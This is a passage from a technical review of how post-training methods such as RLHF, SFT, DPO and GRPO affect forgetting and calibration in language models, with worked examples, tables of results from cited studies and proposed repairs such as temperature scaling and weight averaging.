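Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters outperformed their base versions when the prompt contained only a question, and matched them when it also included solved examples. The exception was TriviaQA, on which they didn't improve. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Anthropic mixed no pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

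The equal scores with solved examples in the prompt are better evidence than the scores without them. A base model often mishandles a question given without examples, so tuning can raise its score on such questions without teaching it anything.

Model size can't fully explain the different results, although Bai and colleagues warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost three to four points on HellaSwag under plain PPO, while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model improved on the same benchmark. The companies' data and methods differed in many ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Anthropic's seven benchmarks also left out translation and SQuADv2, where OpenAI's losses were among the largest.

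### Counting changes question by question

A model's average score can stay level while it loses some facts and gains others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers to each question before and after training. A model can be right both times (retention), wrong both times (non-acquisition), right and then wrong (forgetting), or wrong and then right (backward transfer).

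On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then one lucky one, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions right by luck. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}})$$

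and subtract it from the observed share. The estimate for questions that go from wrong to right by chance has the same value.

On a hypothetical four-option test, accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, with 12% of questions newly wrong and 7% newly right. Before training, the model got $0.20/3$, or 6.7%, of questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 25% gives the share of questions expected to switch in each direction by luck, about 1.7%. Subtracting that share leaves 10.3% forgotten and 5.3% gained. The model originally knew 73.3% of the answers (80% minus 6.7%), so it lost about one in seven of them, although its accuracy fell by only five points.

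The correction is probably too small. If training changed nothing and the model, still 80% accurate, guessed again wherever it didn't know the answer, it would be guessing on 26.7% of four-option questions. On three sixteenths of those, it would be right the first time and wrong the second. That makes 5% of all questions newly wrong, but the formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the remaining 3.7 are counted as forgetting. The formula uses the overall error rate of 20% for questions the model had guessed at, when the error rate on those is 75%. The test can also miss real forgetting, since a model that has forgotten an answer still guesses it correctly a quarter of the time. Small amounts of measured forgetting on such tests may therefore come entirely from guessing.

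### What ordinary training pipelines lose

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks divided into almost 100 subjects. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate at 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Even "low" forgetting can therefore mean that nearly one question in ten went from right to wrong.

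| Training | Examples | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate in all subject groups | Few |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and high in culture | Many in mathematics and logic |
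| Reasoning training of a chat model on little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Few, except in mathematics problems with open answers |
| Reasoning training of a chat model on much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Low to moderate with broad data, high with narrow data | Moderate with broad data, few with narrow data |

Larger models generally forgot less. The peaks in culture and knowledge may be less worrying than they sound, because the categories are odd. In the appendix, Harmon and colleagues list only two tasks under culture, one about sports and one about recommending films. Their knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories.

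Some of the worst results also look like failures to answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct seemed to forget across many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. OpenCodeReasoner models answered with a number when the test required the letter of an option. Code-trained models appeared to forget a lot when given a chat prompt with no solved examples, but considerably less when the prompt included examples. Harmon and colleagues accept that a newly wrong answer may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has. They didn't retrain the models or examine their internal states, so they can't tell whether the knowledge was hidden or erased.

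The same doubt applies to the gains. If a base model had already learned some mathematics but handled the test badly, and tuning improved its responses, it would seem to have learned the mathematics during tuning. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the gains minus the losses as a change in the model's knowledge.

Comparing individual questions revealed losses that averages hid. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the fall in average accuracy suggested little forgetting, but the number of newly wrong answers was moderate. This supports critics of the view, who say that remembering one fact can't compensate for losing another. But as the unchanged model in the example shows, a count of changed answers includes random variation that mostly cancels out in an average. Running the unchanged model twice would give a baseline for that variation.

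Weight averaging, which had worked well in earlier research on RLHF, was unreliable here. Mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3 worse, and mixtures with OpenThinker3 often repeated words without reaching an answer. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights may have moved further apart than in earlier studies, and that averaging two models may work less well than averaging eight or more.

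### Why on-policy training may forget less

In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just produced. RLHF with PPO works this way, whereas SFT and ordinary DPO use a fixed collection of answers. Two groups independently found that on-policy reinforcement learning damages other abilities much less than SFT does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new skill and old abilities. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed.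 When SFT reached similar skill, those scores fell substantially.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen chat models. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the answers used for SFT. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

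| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

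These losses aren't simply the result of a poorly chosen learning rate. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for SFT on the model's own initial answers, the model forgot less but never reached the same target accuracy, even after more passes over the data.

Shenfeld and colleagues offer an explanation based on how far a model's output distribution has to move from where it started. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.45, another correct answer B with probability 0.05, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. If the model instead learns to imitate perfectly a teacher who always writes B, it is also always correct, but the KL divergence is 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding and rescaling gives the always-correct distribution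 closest to the starting model. Under certain conditions, on-policy training converges to the closest always-correct distribution that the network can represent.

GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 showed that real training doesn't always do this. On-policy training can evidently leave a model's other skills intact while still narrowing its answers on the task it is being trained on.

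Both groups tried to rule out other causes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a simple on-policy method that learns only from correct answers, and it retained old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains against wrong answers but uses a fixed dataset, behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw little difference, except with Llama models on IFEval. They conclude that the source of the data matters most.

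Forgetting also depends on how recently the model produced its training data. When Chen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on correct MMLU answers sampled from the initial model, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. By the argument above, this training should have led to the closest correct distribution. It probably didn't because they sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones repeatedly, so the model fitted those particular answers and moved much further than it needed to. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass largely avoided the problem and took less computation than sampling at every step.

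Some theoretical work supports this view. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two separate peaks in a distribution. In this model, SFT on new data alone eventually moves all the probability to the new peak, while mixing in a share $\lambda$ of old examples keeps exactly that share of the probability on the old peak. On-policy learning barely disturbs the old peak when the two are far enough apart, but this result assumes a target distribution that already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives another reason why SFT causes forgetting. In a simple classifier, even correct examples caused forgetting because the model also learned their style, which shifted the boundary between its old answers.

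### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

If distance from the starting model is what matters, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing any old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)]\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. They tested this in a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to say whether a digit was odd or even, and accepted any digit of the right kind as an answer. A quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

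The small network also allowed a causal test. The researchers calculated which correct labels would require the least KL divergence and used them for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that SFT itself doesn't cause the extra forgetting. In language models, however, the same kind of curve explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting.

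Chen and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, but this isn't comparable with the 0.96, which measures the fit of a curve in a small image network. The 0.52 is a linear correlation across 18 language-model runs on three tasks, and pooling those tasks hides much of the relationship because their scales differ so much. KL divergence reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 49 on MMLU, although the largest losses on the two tasks were similar. Calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlations are about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other two. Squared, these give 0.56 and 0.81, which is close to the 0.71 for language models in *RL's Razor*.

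Still, each of those correlations is based on six runs, and much of the pattern comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. Among SFT runs, higher divergence often goes with less forgetting. A small Qwen model trained on its own MMLU answers had a KL divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tests, while the version trained on another model's answers had a divergence of 9.2 and lost 11.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, again with six runs for each combination of model and test. KL divergence on the new task seems to be a useful warning sign, but too unreliable to replace tests of old abilities.

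It can fail partly because, like the penalty in RLHF, it covers only the new prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL divergence on those prompts protects old skills only when the new data are similar enough to the old. This fits the InstructGPT results, in which stronger KL penalties did not fully restore reading scores.

InstructGPT is also evidence against the claim that on-policy training is safe in general, because PPO trained it on its own answers and those scores still fell sharply. The difference may lie in the reward. In the experiments on language models by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues, an answer was either right or wrong, so a model could earn full marks by no longer giving wrong answers. A learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to more polished answers, so the model being trained has no natural point at which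 to stop changing. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of their RLHF training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that even models rewarded for correctness lose the ability to solve some problems they could previously solve.

### Comparing SFT with DPO

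*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tests preference training more directly. It took seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical material using SFT, DPO or both in turn. It then tracked 52 measures of what a model can do, how it responds by default and how reliably it follows a required procedure. Results are percentage changes from the starting model's scores.

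DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT. When both used the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, the average decline was 2.71% for DPO and as much as 12.66% for SFT. DPO might have preserved more here because it taught less, since the same settings can produce different amounts of learning. But DPO also caused less forgetting in the main experiments, where the researchers chose learning rates that gave comparable skill in the new subject.

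The legal results vary widely between abilities. SFT reduced knowledge and skills by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, while DPO largely preserved them. Performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4% with SFT and still fell by about 9% with DPO in the worst-affected families. Answers from the Llama and Gemma models became more than a third shorter after SFT. Gemma became 54.9% less likely to attempt requests with missing details. Some losses were easy to reverse. Running DPO after SFT reduced Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. This suggests that much of the ability remained after SFT, though the model may have relearned some of it from the preference data.

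SFT did this damage even though half of its examples were general material meant to preserve old abilities. Replacing the legal mixture with general data did not consistently help either. Weight averaging and LoRA reduced forgetting but left the models with less legal skill. Unlike Bai and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models.

The results for DPO are hard to reconcile with those for SimPO, which caused about as much forgetting as SFT in *RL's Razor*. One possible explanation is that DPO limits how far the model changes by comparing it with a fixed reference, which SimPO lacks. But Kim and colleagues measured a substantial loss from DPO after three passes over a large set of human comparisons, whereas Thede and colleagues made one pass at a very low learning rate. These results support the claim that much of the loss depends on how developers train.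 They don't establish how much a base model loses in its first round of preference training, because both studies started from finished chat models.

### Changes that leave accuracy intact

A model's most likely answer to every question can stay the same while its confidence and the variety of its answers change greatly. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the first was the most likely before and after preference training, so a test that records only the most likely answer would show no forgetting.

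Accuracy tests can also miss changes in default behaviour. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after legal training. Its score rose by 0.4% on a hard version of MMLU and by 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Their wider set of tests showed this drop, but it doesn't directly measure calibration or variety across repeated answers.

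## Is calibration lost, and do repairs bring it back?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early measurement. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, which included PPO, its ECE was 0.074.

Other results from that year were mixed. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF slightly improved calibration when it started from LLaMA, an early base model from Meta, but worsened it when it started from an instruction-tuned model. A tuned model's confidence can remain useful. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer to a US medical exam question about 96% probability, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

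The gap is much larger in some newer open models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 for the base versions and from 0.33 to 0.66 for the tuned ones, although accuracy changed by at most three points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after tuning.

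These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model always gives one option 100% and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.20 if we count only the chosen answers. It is 0.10 if we count all four options, because the three rejected options have 0% confidence and are each right about 7% of the time.

### Why next-token training produces calibration

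A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the probability the model assigns to that letter can measure its confidence. Confidence in a written answer is harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. A model is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where that share is 70%.

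Nobody trains base models to have this property, but there is a good reason to expect it. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer for a set of questions and is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would bring its confidence down to 60%. The average loss per answer would change by

$$-0.6\log\tfrac{6}{7}-0.4\log\tfrac{4}{3}\approx-0.023$$

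Pretraining minimises this loss, so a model that could easily learn the correction should have learned it already. More generally, let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on question $x$, and let $w$ be any function of confidence with values between −1 and 1. A correction changes the probability of each wording $z$ to

$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\propto p(z\mid x)\,e^{\,w(c(x))\,T(x,z)}$$

where $T(x,z)$ is 1 if $z$ expresses the top answer and 0 otherwise. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn.

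A correction is easy only if the model can predict its own answers. Before writing an answer, it has to adjust the first word according to how its probability is divided among the possible answers. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. To test this, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters to predict the answers of Qwen2.5 base models from the question alone. Calibration was better where the adapters predicted well. Across more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference.

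Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, violates the condition on mathematics problems because the model usually can't predict the result before working it out. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident. Their most common answer to school mathematics problems was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Tuned models were underconfident on the same school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A base model is therefore a poor standard for a tuned model that reasons before it answers, and making the tuned model match the base model could even worsen calibration.

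### Where the loss comes from

Training on rewards gives no similar guarantee. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and on questions of this kind the first is right 60% of the time. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer with probability $q=0.6$. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$. With a KL penalty, the optimal $q$ is below 1 but can still be above 0.6, which would leave the model overconfident.

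Reward models may also contribute to overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that they tend to give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, regardless of their quality.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral-7B base model with two versions fine-tuned from it, one with SFT alone and one with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

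But SFT can still harm calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested successive versions of a tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. ECE was already 14.9% after SFT, then rose to 25.1% after DPO and was 25.2% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The SFT figure doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts calibration only on material like the training data, because example conversations may not resemble medical exams. DPO added about ten points in this series of models, a clearer sign of damage from the preference stage than Karouzos and colleagues found for variety.

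The chat format could also be responsible, because researchers usually test base models with a plain prompt and tuned models with a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effects of tuning and format in six pairs of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. On MMLU, average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with the same plain prompt, and 0.220 for the tuned models in a conversation. The format accounted for only about a sixth of the increase. This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that tuning hides abilities, since returning to a plain prompt recovered little of the lost calibration.

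Measurements inside the network are more favourable to that view. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of the answer options at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. When both versions chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed close through the intermediate layers, and the tuned version was more confident at the end. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. So at least where the answers matched, tuning seems to have changed the model's confidence in its decision much more than the decision itself.

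### Adjusting the confidence scale

If only the scale of confidence has changed, a simple adjustment may restore it. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores $z_i$ for the answer options by a single number $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

With two options and $\tau=2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. The model still chooses the same answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Developers normally choose $\tau$ using questions with known answers, which can be expensive to collect in specialist fields.

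Luo and colleagues (2025) used a base model to choose the temperature $\tau$ without an answer key. They ran the base and tuned models on the same questions and chose the $\tau$ that minimized the KL divergence between their probabilities. They used only questions on which the two models agreed, because including disagreements would raise $\tau$ too far and make the tuned model underconfident. If the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an even share of the probability, the best $\tau$ for that question is infinite.

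The base model doesn't have to be the one the tuned model was built from. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base version, but using the base version of Gemma 3 12B, which had an ECE of 4.4% on MedMCQA, reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B improved from 23.7% to 8.6% on MMLU, slightly better than the 9.7% that ordinary temperature scaling achieved with a small set of labelled questions.

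The method in the 2026 paper on processing inside the network also adjusts only a temperature, but uses the intermediate layers to choose it. It reduced ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. A single temperature per model chosen with labelled data reduced ECE further, to 1.5% and 2.3%, removing about 86% of the original calibration error in each model.

### Retraining and weight averaging

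In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead retrained four models already trained with RLHF or DPO. They argue that preference training trains a model to concentrate on one of two answers, and that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on the correct letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. This is next-token training again, so we would expect calibration to improve under Nakkiran and colleagues' theory.

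The models were tested on other questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the retraining. All figures are expected calibration error (ECE), in per cent.

| Model | Familiar sources: tuned | Temperature scaling | Retraining | ARC-Challenge: tuned | Temperature scaling | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
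| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

On familiar sources, retraining reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51% and beat temperature scaling for every model. On ARC-Challenge, retraining still helped every model, but temperature scaling did slightly better on two of the four. Retraining also raised accuracy a little, and results on tests of preferred answers stayed about the same. Xiao and colleagues chose badly calibrated models, so the gains may be smaller for other models.

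A more aggressive version also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Llama's accuracy on the familiar sources rose from 62% to 83%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.0%, compared with 2.4% for the milder version. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above some level of accuracy, though they can't yet calculate that level for a given network.

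Hu and colleagues averaged the weights of the base and tuned models, which needs no training or labelled questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a mixture of 70% tuned and 30% base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. It also answered 33.0% of questions correctly, compared with 29.1% for the tuned model and 31.5% for the base model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, a mixture with 90% tuned model reduced ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 with accuracy almost unchanged.

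The two tests favoured different mixtures, although Hu and colleagues report that an equal mix worked well across benchmarks. Mixtures with more weight on the base model also produced more toxic text and, in the Gemma models, followed instructions less well. Harmon and colleagues found that weight averaging did not reliably preserve accuracy in other models, so a developer would need to test each new mixture.

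### Low error and knowing which answers are right

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 75 are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. Relabelling every answer as 75% confident reduces the ECE to zero, but the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so someone who wants to find the 25 mistakes still has to check all 100 answers.

Now suppose a repair assigns 90% confidence to 50 of the answers, 45 of them right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, 30 of them right. ECE is again zero. Unlike the blanket relabelling, which only masks the loss, this repair restores useful confidence scores, since checking the 50 less confident answers would find 20 of the 25 mistakes.

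AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) distinguishes the useful repair from the blanket relabelling. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC stays at 0.5 after the blanket relabelling but rises to 0.70 after the useful repair. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), improves in both cases, falling from 0.228 to 0.188 with relabelling alone and to 0.165 with the useful repair. A better Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

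Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence levels but mostly preserves their order. With two options, it can't change which of two answers has higher confidence, and with four it usually changes the order only slightly. If a tuned model gives its better answers 99% confidence and its worse ones 95%, the information needed for calibration is still there, and adjusting a single temperature can recover it. Temperature scaling can't help if every answer has the same confidence.

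Luo and colleagues applied GPT-4o's type of repair to other models and tested its practical use by accepting only answers above confidence thresholds from 0.55 to 0.95. Accuracy on the accepted answers rose after the repair. But with a fixed threshold, accuracy can rise even if the repair doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. If 50 answers with 90% accuracy have 99% confidence, and 50 with 60% accuracy have 95% confidence, a 90% threshold accepts all of them, with 75% accuracy. Correcting the confidence levels to 90% and 60% leaves only the better half, with 90% accuracy. A fairer test would accept the same number of answers before and after the repair.

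Some published repairs lower ECE without improving discrimination. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, a version of PPO that adjusted rewards according to stated confidence reduced the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 0.173 to 0.046. The area under the curve barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.584. In an extreme case, Xiao and colleagues trained a model on calibration error alone. Its ECE was close to zero, but its accuracy was 25%, the same as random guessing among four options.

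Changing the prompt raises the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were less confident in an answer when it seemed to come from the user than when it seemed to be the model's own. Presenting answers as the user's lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. But they asked about all four options in turn, so exactly a quarter of the proposed answers were right, and a model that always gave 25% confidence would have had no calibration error. Average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, so much of the improvement could have come from lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

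In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of training models on mathematics problems, measuring ECE and AUROC. STaR repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions. EpiCaR also trains the model to judge whether a solution is right, using its wrong solutions as well. They defined confidence as the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its solution is correct.

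| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | None | 7.6 | 0.376 | 0.555 |
| Llama 3 3B | STaR | 7.4 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3 3B | EpiCaR | 8.6 | 0.108 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 41.4 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | STaR | 38.2 | 0.124 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | EpiCaR | 42.3 | 0.297 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 40.7 | 0.093 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3 4B | STaR | 43.2 | 0.273 | 0.765 |
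| Qwen3 4B | EpiCaR | 43.5 | 0.137 | 0.835 |

EpiCaR cut the Llama model's ECE by about 70% but hardly improved its ability to recognise right answers. That model is wrong more than 90% of the time, so it could lower its ECE just by saying "no" more often. The smallest Qwen model looks worse by ECE alone, which tripled, but its AUROC rose from below chance to 0.637. Temperature scaling then brought its ECE down to 0.079, so training had taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, and only the scale of its confidence was off.

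The evidence for the main repairs is incomplete. Xiao and colleagues tested unseen questions from another source but judged confidence only by ECE, which Hu and colleagues also relied on. Yeom and colleagues measured AUROC after weight averaging, but they averaged STaR models with their starting versions, which tells us little about repairing preference tuning. Luo and colleagues' 2025 method chose a separate temperature for each subject in the MMLU experiments, so those experiments didn't test it on new subjects.

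*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a stronger result on discrimination. Qwen3 4B Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, and further SFT brought it to an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. For tasks with written answers, the researchers trained it on its own correct solutions. But the training data covered all seven benchmark tasks, so the result doesn't show that the repair would work on other tasks.

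### Rehearsal and current models

None of these studies tests whether rehearsal during preference training preserves calibration. The nearest comparison is STaR, which trains a model on its own outputs. It had little effect on Llama's calibration and tripled Qwen3 4B's ECE, though it improved Qwen's AUROC. But STaR keeps only correct solutions, so the model gets no signal about how common its wrong answers are. Rehearsal meant to preserve the whole distribution would keep the mistakes too.

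The theory of next-token calibration suggests that mixing old text into preference training could help, because it would restore a loss that penalises overconfidence, at least on similar text. Plain exam questions are common on the web, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that most of the drop in calibration was already present with plain prompts. Rehearsal could therefore help considerably on such questions, but much less in conversations, where the reward still favours a narrow answer.

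There is little public information about calibration in the largest current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, examined technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine reported results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review covered only a selection of models, and later releases may differ. The 2026 measurements of base and tuned pairs come from open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and it would be risky to assume frontier models have calibration errors of the same size.

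### An experiment to settle the question

A good test would start with an open model whose base and SFT versions are both available. Researchers would run the same preference training with no rehearsal, with rehearsal on old web text, and with rehearsal on the base model's unfiltered answers to questions. They would repeat each run several times and compare the models at the same average reward, since a model might otherwise look better calibrated only because it had learned less from the preferences.

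Researchers would then choose a temperature for each model using one group of subjects and test it on another. They should test plain and conversational prompts, and written answers as well as multiple choice. They should report ECE and AUROC, measuring AUROC on questions where all the models give the same answer. Otherwise a model could appear to discriminate better only because it got different questions wrong.

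If the model tuned without rehearsal matched the base model's AUROC and a single temperature fixed its ECE on new subjects, tuning would have changed only the scale of confidence, and rehearsal would be unnecessary for this purpose. If its AUROC fell and rehearsal prevented the fall, rehearsal would be preserving information that temperature scaling can't recover. If rehearsal lowered ECE but left AUROC just as low, it would only hide the loss of that information.

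## Can a tuned model still do what it no longer does by default?

A changed default does little harm if users can undo it by asking, but developers want users to be able to do this for some behaviours and not others. If training has made a model favour personal choice over duty to family, users who put family first still need it to be able to take their side. But a developer who has trained a model not to insult people would rather the ability were gone, or at least hard to bring back.

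### Training towards one side of a disagreement

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a reasonable disagreement and tracked how well they could still take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions with two defensible answers each, about everyday decisions such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural values, including attitudes to hierarchy, uncertainty, competition and the group's claims on the individual.

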